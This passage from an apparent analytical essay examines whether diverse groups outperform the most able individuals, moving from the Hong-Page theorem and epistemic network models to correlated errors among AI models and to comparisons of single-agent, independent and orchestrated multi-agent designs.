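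Thompson's main criticism is that this is obvious. If everyone together always succeeds and the best individual sometimes fails, then everyone together beats any number of copies of the best individual. She also found that the theorem is false as Hong and Page state it. In her counterexample, four solutions have the values 1, 2, 2 and 3. The best problem-solver gets stuck at one of the solutions worth 2. A second problem-solver can move on from there, as the theorem requires, but only to the other solution worth 2, and a third moves back to the first, so the group never reaches the solution worth 3. The proof works if no two solutions have the same value.

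She also objects that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring people, because an employer cannot fill fifty jobs from six applicants. This objection has less force for AI agents, because a company that fills fifty places with the best available model gets fifty copies of it, as in the proof.

But AI copies also break one of the theorem's assumptions. Thompson writes that ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house will paint the same wall ten times, while ten people would divide up the walls. AI agents running the same model can also divide up work if somebody gives them different instructions or they can talk to each other. Fifty copies may then achieve more than one copy could, but they would still have trouble with a problem that they all get wrong in the same way.

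### What the simulation adds

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which is more informative than the theorem. It places 2,000 values around a ring. Each agent has a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20, and it moves forward by one of those steps whenever that takes it to a higher value. Of the 6,840 possible agents, ten chosen at random did better together than the ten with the best individual results.

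Thompson reproduced this result but denies that diversity explains it. Hong and Page measured how different two agents are by counting the positions in which their lists disagree. When Thompson assembled groups that were as diverse as possible by this measure, they did worse than a typical random group. She attributes the random groups' success to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve algorithms.

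The lists that Thompson prints from one run suggest a simpler explanation. The ten best agents have only ten different step sizes between them, while the ten random agents have nineteen. An agent stops only when none of its three steps leads to a higher value, so a relay of the ten best stops at any value that is higher than ten particular others, and the random group stops only at a value higher than nineteen. If the values around the ring are random, that is about one place in eleven for the best agents and one in twenty for the random ones. So the random group did benefit from diversity, but the official measure misses this kind of diversity. Three of the ten best agents have the steps 6, 10 and 17 in different orders. The measure can treat such agents as completely different, even though they get stuck in exactly the same places. A group can therefore get the highest possible score with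 only ten step sizes between its members.

Later papers have also criticised the theorem. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) rejects Page's response to Thompson. It removes assumptions that concern neither diversity nor ability, such as the supply of clones, and proves a theorem of the same type in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the models and reaches the milder conclusion that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models do not provide reliable evidence of when it does.

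Diverse groups do well partly because values around the ring are random, so an agent's score in one place is a poor guide to how it will do in another. On a smoother landscape, where neighbouring solutions have similar values, the best performers tend to win, though a larger choice of step sizes can give diverse groups the advantage again. Hong and Page point out that larger groups of top performers are more varied, which improves their relative performance.

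An agent that gets stuck in different places from the rest of a group can still be worth more to the group than a better agent that gets stuck where the others do. This is a more modest claim than "diversity trumps ability". It is plausible for AI agents too, but neither the theorem nor the simulation shows how much ability a controller should give up for this kind of diversity.

### Scientists who agree too early

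The searchers in Hong and Page's model stay different however long they work together, but real searchers read each other's results and may agree before they find the right answer.

Research on stomach ulcers went wrong when most researchers relied on the same flawed study. By 1900, several researchers had seen bacteria in the stomach, and both bacteria and excess acid seemed possible causes of ulcers. In 1954, a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacterium well. Most researchers then abandoned the bacterial theory. A few doctors went on using antibiotics, including John Lykoudis in Greece, whom the authorities eventually fined for it. In 1979, 25 years after Palmer's study, Robin Warren saw the bacterium in a human stomach. His colleague Barry Marshall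 later drank a solution containing it, became ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman built models of how a whole field can make such a mistake even when everyone in it acts reasonably. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes them using doctors who choose between two drugs. The old drug works half the time. The new one works either slightly more often or slightly less often, and the doctors don't know which. Each doctor starts with a random belief about the new drug, prescribes whichever drug seems better, and uses Bayes' rule to update her belief on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. Only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce evidence about it, so if it is better but they all give it up, no more evidence arrives and the mistake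 becomes permanent.

Zollman compared groups of three to ten doctors. In some, everyone saw everyone else's results, and in others the doctors formed a circle and each saw only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner, but the circles were more likely to agree on the better drug. When the new drug has a run of bad results by chance, everyone in a fully connected group sees them at once, whereas in a circle they discourage only a few doctors and the rest keep testing the drug.

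The effect depends on how hard the drugs are to tell apart. In Zollman's models, the new drug works 50.1% of the time. If a doctor gives it to 1,000 patients, there is about a 46% chance that it will help fewer than half of them, so the doctor can learn almost nothing from a single round of results. If the drug worked 55% of the time, that chance would be less than one in a thousand.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with success rates of up to 70%, as many as 6,000 patients per round and groups of up to 100. They found that limiting communication helped only when the group was small, the doctors had little data and the two drugs were nearly equally effective. Otherwise it only slowed everyone down. They also point out that a group facing a hard question can improve its chances without keeping information from its members. Collecting more data before anyone changes her mind would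 be an obvious way to do this.

Zollman found that stubbornness, like poor communication, can keep a group testing alternatives. Doctors with strong initial beliefs keep testing the new drug even when they can see everyone's bad results. But if stubborn doctors also hear little from each other, they may never agree. The group needs its members to differ for a while and then agree. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many apparently unrelated factors help groups by prolonging this temporary diversity. These include slowness to change habits, errors in passing on messages and sparse networks.

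### Why fast networks win some tests and lose others

David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar effect in 2007, in a simulation of agents searching a landscape with many hills, where higher points are better solutions. Each agent copies its contacts' best solution if that is better than its own. Otherwise, it tries a small change to its own. When everyone can see everyone else, a good solution spreads to the whole group immediately, and average performance rises fast. But then all the agents are on one hill, which usually isn't the highest. Agents that can see only their immediate neighbours improve more slowly but end up with better solutions, because the group explores several hills for longer.

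Winter Mason and Duncan Watts got the opposite result with people. *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012) reports 256 online experiments, each with 16 participants who searched for solutions to a complex problem and could see some of the others' solutions. Groups did better in networks that spread information quickly, even though Mason and Watts had chosen a type of landscape that was supposed to favour slow networks. People in the fast networks also explored more.

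Barkoczi and Galesic produced both results on the same landscape by changing only how agents decide what to copy. They simulated 100 agents in ten different networks, and each agent looked at three others before every move. When agents copied the best solution they saw, slow networks did better, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but when they copied the most common solution, fast networks did better, as in Mason and Watts's experiment. Under either rule, agents switched only to solutions better than their own.

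On complex landscapes, copying the most common solution led to better results in every network, even though it seems likely to produce conformity. A very good solution that only one agent has found is rarely the most common, so it spreads slowly. Agents that see nothing worth copying go back to making changes of their own. A fast network then helps because good solutions might otherwise hardly spread at all. If agents instead rush to copy the best solution, a slow network helps by slowing the copying.

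Barkoczi and Galesic cannot be certain that the people in Mason and Watts's experiment followed the majority, but in the published data, participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution when two or three of their contacts had it.

Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) offer another explanation in *Copy or collaborate?*, that people collaborate as well as copy. In their simulation, each of 16 agents has one of 100 skills, and each skill reveals different solutions near the agent's current position. An agent collaborates by asking its contacts what they would try next in its place, so it sees possibilities that its own skill would miss. Slow networks were better when agents mostly copied, and fast networks were better when they mostly collaborated.

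Copying also had a more basic drawback in that it narrowed the group's search. It raised the group's average result, but on the complex landscape, the best solution found by a group that only copied was worse than the best found by agents that never communicated. The best result matters more for a team that needs one breakthrough, though the average might matter more for a café chain that wants to serve a decent lunch at every location.

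Groups could get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later. Even a single round of collaboration, followed by copying, let the fully connected network beat the slow one on both measures. Collaboration helped in this model because the agents had different skills. An agent that asks a contact with the same skill learns of no new solutions, so a group of identical copies would gain nothing from collaborating, however fast they communicated.

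The experiment with people that seems closest to pure copying is in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020). In 16 competitions to build better statistical models, data scientists adopted a solution only if it was better than their own. Groups with slow networks consistently found better solutions. Both explanations would predict this, and it makes Lazer and Friedman's result harder to dismiss as an artefact of simulation.

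So the effect of communication speed on search depends on whether agents use what they hear to end their search or to extend it, and, as Rosenstock and colleagues found, on how easily they could mistake a worse option for a better one. Sometimes agents do best if they don't communicate until the end. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared groups whose members worked alone, with the best solution chosen afterwards, to chains in which each person built on the last person's solution. Which method did better depended on how complex the problem was and how much of it each person could change.

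### Perfect coordination can end the search too soon

AI agents could share every result immediately, as the copies in Patel's automated firm would. Such a firm would rarely repeat a known mistake, but it might stop searching too early.

Suppose ten cafés each try a new pie for a week. The pie is slightly better than the old one, but sales vary so much that each café independently has a 40% chance of seeing it do worse. If each café decides on its own figures, about four of them will drop the pie, and the chance that all ten do so is about 1 in 10,000. If they pool their results and all follow the total, the chance of wrongly dropping the pie falls from 40% to about 21%. But when the total is misleading, all ten drop the pie, and no café is still selling it to discover the mistake.

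Pooling helps next week's sales by raising each café's chance of serving the better pie from 60% to 79%. But it hurts learning, because the chance that the whole chain abandons that pie rises from almost nothing to one in five. Better communication has therefore reduced exploration, even though the cafés have lost no information.

This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem that free information cannot hurt a single decision-maker who uses it well. Each café, like each of Zollman's doctors, chooses what looks best now and gives no weight to what a further trial would teach. A head office that valued that knowledge could pool all the results and still tell two cafés to keep selling the pie. The chain would then have the better forecast and keep gathering evidence, though those two cafés might lose money. Separate owners could agree on the same plan, although each would rather somebody else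 ran the trial.

A controller could also delay sharing, for example by letting teams of agents work separately for a month before comparing their results. It could also choose which agents share information with each other. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found in simulations that agents should work close to others with similar knowledge but different abilities, because this keeps the group as a whole more varied in the long run.

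These findings concern differences between searchers in their methods, starting points, beliefs or information. A single controller can employ searchers who differ in these ways, so none of the findings depends on having separate controllers. For example, one laboratory could hire all six of Thompson's problem-solvers, and one health service could arrange its doctors in a circle.

*Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* comes closest to an exception. It models scientists who judge approaches by different standards. They did best when they communicated constantly and shared every approach they found, even those they thought worthless, because an approach that is useless to one scientist may be what another needs. Separate controllers with different aims would naturally have different standards, whereas a single controller would have to give its agents standards it doesn't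 share and keep results that look worthless by its own.

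## Whether AI agents under one owner can be made to differ

The controller of ten thousand AI agents usually has copies of one or a few models, so it has to create differences between them itself, whereas a health service that wants different opinions can hire doctors who trained in different places. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a controller can do this to some extent. They also show that rival companies' models differ less than one might expect, which limits what separate controllers gain by using different companies' models.

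### How alike copies are

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, bet against each other. Each question had one true answer and one false one, and the copies took turns buying shares in the answer they thought was true. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. By the formula for correlated judges, ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty were worth less than 1.5. The answer the market favoured was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%).

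Copies don't always give the same answer, because a language model chooses its words partly at random, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows that this randomness helps little. The paper tested small models on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. When a model answers the same question many times, its answers scatter independently around a central value that is usually wrong. Averaging removes the scatter but not the error in the central value. Across all the questions, the errors of two answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model are therefore equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models to about 1.65.

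The figure may be lower than 0.70 for other kinds of task. Begin and colleagues took their questions from TruthfulQA, a test based on popular misconceptions, which models probably pick up from the same texts. Each question had only two possible answers, so any two copies that got it wrong gave the same answer. Most of the experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

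### How alike rival companies' models are

A controller could rent models from several companies instead of copying one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to measure how much they differ. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. The rate was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher if the two models came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

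Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. A customer who bought the second model to check the first would have got almost no independent check.

AI models seem to share more of their errors than people do, though some overlap is expected in both because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.1.

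*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested fifteen newer models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of fairly easy tests, the errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.53 within the same family and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. At these correlations, ten different models from one family would count as 1.7 independent judges on the easy tests and 2.2 on the harder one, while ten from different families would count as 1.9 and 2.3.

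So a controller that used only one company's models would lose little of the diversity now available, as long as it used several different models rather than copies of one. This is partly because there is little diversity to lose. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) mention shared data sources and training on other models' output as possible reasons why different companies' models resemble each other, but they could not test either because companies keep training details private.

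This resemblance is a problem for separate controllers too. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If twenty employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each employer instead picked one of twenty language models at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none. Careful human recruiters would presumably have rejected some of those applicants too, as unsuitable. But an applicant whom the models tend to underrate gains much less than one would hope from applying to twenty employers.

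### What mixing models achieves

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, report the most striking result in favour of mixing different agents. They gave seven tests of reasoning and knowledge to groups of 2 to 16 agents, using three open-weight models from Alibaba, Meta and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. In some groups every agent ran the same model with the same instructions, while in others the agents had different personas, such as "a careful logician", different models, or both. The agents in each group then voted on the answer.

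| Agents differ in | Agents needed to match 16 alike | Accuracy with that many | Best accuracy with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Persona | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Model | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Persona and model | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

Two agents that differed in both ways did slightly better than sixteen that were alike, whether the agents voted or debated for four rounds.

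The comparison between two agents and sixteen is weaker evidence for diversity than it looks. Two voters who disagree have no majority, and if a coin toss breaks the tie, the pair will be right exactly as often as its members are on average, however different they are. Unless Yang and colleagues broke ties in a better way, the pair must have won because its members gave better answers individually, perhaps because of their personas. The last column of the table is more convincing evidence, since larger groups can outvote a mistake. It also suggests that personas add little on their own (half a point) and more when the models also differ (about five points).

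The scores for identical agents are also averages over the three models. A controller wouldn't choose its model at random, so the relevant comparison is with sixteen copies of the best one. Yang and colleagues ran a smaller test of two OpenAI models on a single formal logic benchmark. Varied instructions raised GPT-5 mini's score from 0–6% to 35–55%. Guessing would score about 25% on this four-option test, so the low starting score probably reflects a fault in how the model gave its answers, and the rise shows little about diversity.

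When some models are clearly better than others, mixing them can make results worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. The best model got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all fifteen got 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option, so the vote often went to a shared mistake. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but some of that is luck, because one of fifteen models will often guess the right option.

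The gap between 84.3% and 98.4% matters a great deal if the controller can check answers. On Chen's harder test, the best of the fifteen models was right 85% of the time, and at least one of the fifteen was right on 97% of questions. A controller that could reliably recognise a correct answer could try all fifteen and reduce its failures from 15% to 3%. Without that ability, it has to guess which model to believe. Chen built four programs to choose the best model for each question, and none did reliably better than always using the best model overall. One of them, a language model that read a summary of every model's strengths, chose the same model every time.

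Checking also has a limit. In a larger comparison of 67 models from 21 providers, Chen found that all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3%. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that no current model can answer some questions, and that pairwise measurements understate the number of such questions.

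### When a second model is meant to catch mistakes

Companies often use one AI model to check another's work, and it seems sensible to choose the checker from a different family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with fifteen open-weight models from five families. They were interested in false agreement, in which both models accept the same false claim and so nobody notices a problem. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate of false agreement is

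p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Choosing the second model from another family reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. (These figures come from reading each model's verdict off its internal activity. With a different way of reading it, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.)

The gain from diversity is so small that a modest loss of accuracy can cancel it. Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims. If ρ is 0.36, the formula gives a false agreement rate of 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8%. Using a model from another family, with a ρ of 0.26, lowers the rate to 8.2%. But if that model accepts 26% of false claims, the rate is back at 9.8%.

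A controller may do better to measure how much models differ than to go by who made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a file-compression program to compare 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts. The program can compress two texts together into less space if they have a similar structure. After allowing for the length of the responses and the characters in them, pairs of models that differed more by this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks, although the association was modest.

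They then chose groups of five models that differed as much as possible. These groups, answering by majority vote, gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Once the structural difference was held fixed, differences in the responses' meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes. Agents may therefore express quite different ideas in conversation and still fail on the same questions.

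### Do all models have the same ideas?

The tests so far have right answers, but a controller looking for new products or lines of research needs variety on questions with many good answers. Jiang and colleagues argue that models lack this variety, and call their sameness an "Artificial Hivemind". They had more than 70 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, then used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with scores approaching 1 for texts that mean the same. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models from many companies mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group wrote that it is a weaver.

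*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes much of this. Jiang and colleagues' reference point was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more similar than that, because they are about the same thing. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than Jiang and colleagues' comparison implied.

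Schaeffer and colleagues also did not find two clusters of metaphors for time. In 750 answers from fifteen newer models, the river appeared in 80.5% and the weaver in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images. In the part of the original data they obtained, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. This corrects the description, but one dominant metaphor is no more reassuring than two for a controller who wants variety. It is also unclear whether people would give more varied answers. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and nobody has yet collected a good set of human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot but suspected that AI had written most of the answers people sent in.

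The rarer images still matter for search, where the controller needs only one good idea. Most of them came from answers that listed several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that chose just one, 85% used the river. This suggests that a model can avoid repeating itself when its context includes what it has already proposed. Copies working separately don't have each other's proposals, but a controller could give them a list of ideas already taken.

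### Instructions and randomness

The easiest way to make copies differ is to give them different instructions. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles in the betting market, such as sceptic or domain expert. The correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44, which made the ten equivalent to about 2.0 independent forecasters instead of 1.6. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, but that difference could easily be chance. Mixing two model families lowered the correlation slightly further, to 0.40.

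Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Another told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. All five increased variety by most of the measures used, and the poet prompt more than tripled one measure. However, when an AI model sorted the answers by their main idea, the number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The most common idea's share of the answers that could be sorted fell from 48% to about 35%. Much of the extra variety may therefore lie in the wording, and a head office that used this method to invent lunch dishes might get ten different descriptions of very similar dishes.

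*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* gives another hint of how much instructions can change models' answers. Some of its models answered under several versions of the prompt, and the version shifted all of a team's answers together, but this accounted for at most 11% of the variation in errors. Mixing versions within a team would cancel some of this shared shift but not the rest of the variation.

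A controller can also raise the sampling temperature, which makes a model more likely to choose improbable words. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation between agents' errors fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy hardly changed. At 1.5 the correlation was only 0.21, but accuracy fell to 61.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Spreading ten agents over a range of temperatures reduced the correlation to 0.45 and lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Agents that make random mistakes also have low error correlation, so it is useful only if the agents still do better than guessing.

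### Separate evidence

Copies of an agent have better reason to disagree when they have different information. If ten copies forecast Saturday's customers from the same sales figures, they will all miss a street festival that isn't in the figures. A copy that has also read the council's notices can correct the others. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) uses the term "pseudo-diversity" for groups of agents that seem to deliberate but have correlated errors, and argues that adding agents to a debate helps little unless they draw on independent models, tools or evidence. Liu supports this with simulations and some runs of real agents, which were meant to illustrate the mechanism, not to estimate the size of the effect in practice.

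A single controller can easily use this method because it can decide which agent reads what. The method works less well when the problem is how the model interprets evidence, since copies with the same blind spot will overlook the same thing in ten different reports. It also requires the controller to keep its agents from sharing everything at once, so they lose some of the speed that makes copies attractive.

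### Different training

Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity between copies to preference training, the stage in which a model learns to give the kind of answer that people, or another model, preferred when comparing two answers. The Allen Institute for AI has released versions of its Tulu 3 models from before and after this stage, so its effect can be measured directly. Preference training raised the error correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

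A controller that trains its own models could make them more diverse by skipping preference training for some of them, but it would lose accuracy. In the larger model, preference training raised accuracy from 68% to 78%. Without it, ten copies are worth 1.9 forecasters instead of 1.3, which is unlikely to make up for losing ten percentage points of accuracy. Training several models towards different preferences looks more promising, though Begin and colleagues didn't test it.

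Training several large models is expensive, and today several companies pay for it. A controller that rents models from five of them gets diversity that others have paid to create. If one controller took over all of AI development, it would have to keep paying for models that were worse on average than its best one, on the chance that they would be right where the best one was wrong. It would face no technical barrier to maintaining this diversity. Judging by Chen's figures, a single company's models can already differ nearly as much as models from rival companies do.

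### Separate populations

Another method uses a single model but separates the lines of work it produces. In evolutionary search, a program stores a population of candidate solutions, asks a language model to alter some of the better ones, tests the results and keeps those that score well. In a single population, the descendants of one early success soon crowd out everything else. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023), therefore used several populations, called islands, that developed separately. Every few hours it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each of those with the best program from a surviving island. This let the islands pursue different approaches for a while before good ones spread, much as slow networks do for groups in the studies of collective search.

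FunSearch found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than any known before. A cap set is a collection of points on a certain kind of grid, no three of which lie on a line. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, also used islands (separate populations), and in 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous general method, which dated from 1969. These results show that one owner can run a productive search with separate populations, but not how much the separation contributed. The method also depends on a quick automatic test of each candidate solution.

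### The mathematics results of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a single unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. One owner with one model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems, and worked on more of them at once than any university department could.

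The agents did different things because they had different problems. The result doesn't show how many approaches the model would try on one problem, or whether another model would have solved some of the 3,600 or so on which it reported no progress. If copies of the model fail on the same problems, running it many more times would help less on those problems than its success elsewhere suggests. Mathematics also suits this approach unusually well, because a checker can reject bad proofs. About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. The company withdrew three of the papers over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

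Later the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that any method for solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, must take exponentially longer as the number of variables grows. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Two rival controllers had thus worked on the same question and reached the same conclusion within weeks of each other.

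The second refutation added much less to exploration than the first, since either company alone would have overturned the hypothesis. But a second route to such a surprising result is a useful check, and if one company had failed or kept its work secret, the other would still have published. The case doesn't support the idea that separate controllers will naturally choose different problems. Both companies had strong models and a reason to try famous problems.

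One coincidence can't establish how common duplication is, because people are more likely to notice two laboratories solving the same famous problem than one laboratory trying an obscure one. Measuring duplication properly would require each company's full list of attempts, including the failures. A single controller could compare its teams' planned attempts before they start and assign the second team to a different problem. Rivals could do the same if they revealed their plans to each other, but they are seldom willing to.

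### When separate users choose the same tools

Science provides a larger test of whether independent decision-makers stay diverse when they use similar tools. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

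Hao and colleagues measured breadth by mapping papers so that those about similar subjects lay close together, then comparing how much of the map equal-sized samples covered. Papers that used AI covered 4.63% less of the map than papers that didn't. The pattern appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of about two hundred smaller fields. AI was also associated with 22% less engagement between scientists who built on the same work. No central authority told these scientists what to study. They seem to have moved towards the same subjects because AI works best where there is plenty of data.

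The reduction is small and is only correlated with AI use. Scientists in crowded, data-rich fields may have been the first to find AI useful. Most of the papers also used older kinds of machine learning, which need large datasets, while an agent that reads articles or plans experiments may not. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in early data on language models, but they call that analysis preliminary.

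*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In a sample of more than a million papers, those that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, defined as a combination of novelty and citations. The two findings are compatible, because a paper can combine ideas in an unusual way and still be on the same subject as everyone else's. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) finds the same contrast in its review of experiments on creative work, where AI tends to improve what each person produces but make the results more alike. Each scientist has good reason to use AI, and none of them bears the loss when other subjects are neglected, whereas a single controller would bear that loss but might not notice it.

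## How centrally directed and self-organising groups of AI agents compare in tests

Whether its agents are identical or different, a controller can put one in charge of the others, let them organise themselves, or give the whole job to a single agent. Researchers have compared these arrangements on identical tasks, but in almost every test, one experimenter owns all the agents, sets their goals and can stop any of them. Most of the tests therefore compare ways for one controller to organise work, even when researchers call a group decentralised. Only tests that give agents conflicting interests resemble a world of separate controllers. The tests are also weak evidence about exploration, because every task has a fixed goal and a score.

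### Five ways to organise a task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five designs:

- One agent does the whole task.
- Three independent agents each attempt it without communicating, and their answers are simply joined together.
- An orchestrator, which is a fourth agent, divides the task among three workers, checks what they send back and can give them more to do, for up to five rounds.
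- Three peers debate the task for three rounds and try to agree.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator, but its workers can also send each other some messages.

They tested these designs with nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on six benchmarks, making 260 combinations (one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks). All the designs had the same tools and instructions. They were also meant to have the same computing budget, so that a group couldn't win by doing more work, but the budgets may not have matched very closely. Overall, orchestrated groups succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%), but had only a third as many successes per thousand tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This implies that they used about three times as many tokens.

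The table shows the single agent's success rate on five of the benchmarks and how much higher or lower each group's rate was, as a percentage of the single agent's rate.

| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Peers | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
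| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

Financial questions are easy to divide. If a question concerns a merger, one agent can read the news while another reads the company's filings and a third works out the effect on its operations. A single agent that does all this in turn tends to look at too little. Orchestrated groups gained 80.8%, but agents that never communicated gained 57%, so much of the gain didn't depend on having an orchestrator. Groups of peers did nearly as well as orchestrated groups, falling short by about one of the benchmark's fifty questions.

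The planning tasks involve making an object in the game Minecraft, where each step changes what is possible next. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the object. In an example from Kim and colleagues, an orchestrated group had one agent look up the recipe, another check the materials and a third craft the object, although only the third agent was needed. The group used up its budget on messages. Every kind of group did worse than a single agent, from 39% worse for the hybrid to 70% worse for independent agents.

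Kim and colleagues attribute the peers' gain on web tasks to searching many paths in parallel. But independent agents also search in parallel, and their scores fell by 35%. Parallel search seems to help only if the results are compared. The peers' gain is also small in absolute terms, from 31.8% to 34.7%.

Kim and colleagues estimated that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times and orchestrated groups 4.4 times. An orchestrator can compare its workers' findings before using them, whereas independent agents' mistakes go into the answer unchecked. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work their failures to coordinate caused. They don't mean that independent groups got 17 times as many tasks wrong. Independent groups failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents, and orchestrated groups failed about as often as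 single agents. After allowing for other differences between the designs, the researchers found no significant link between error amplification and success.

A smaller test combined strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did slightly better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. If that result holds up, centrally directed groups gain more from strong workers than from a strong orchestrator.

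### How far the results generalise

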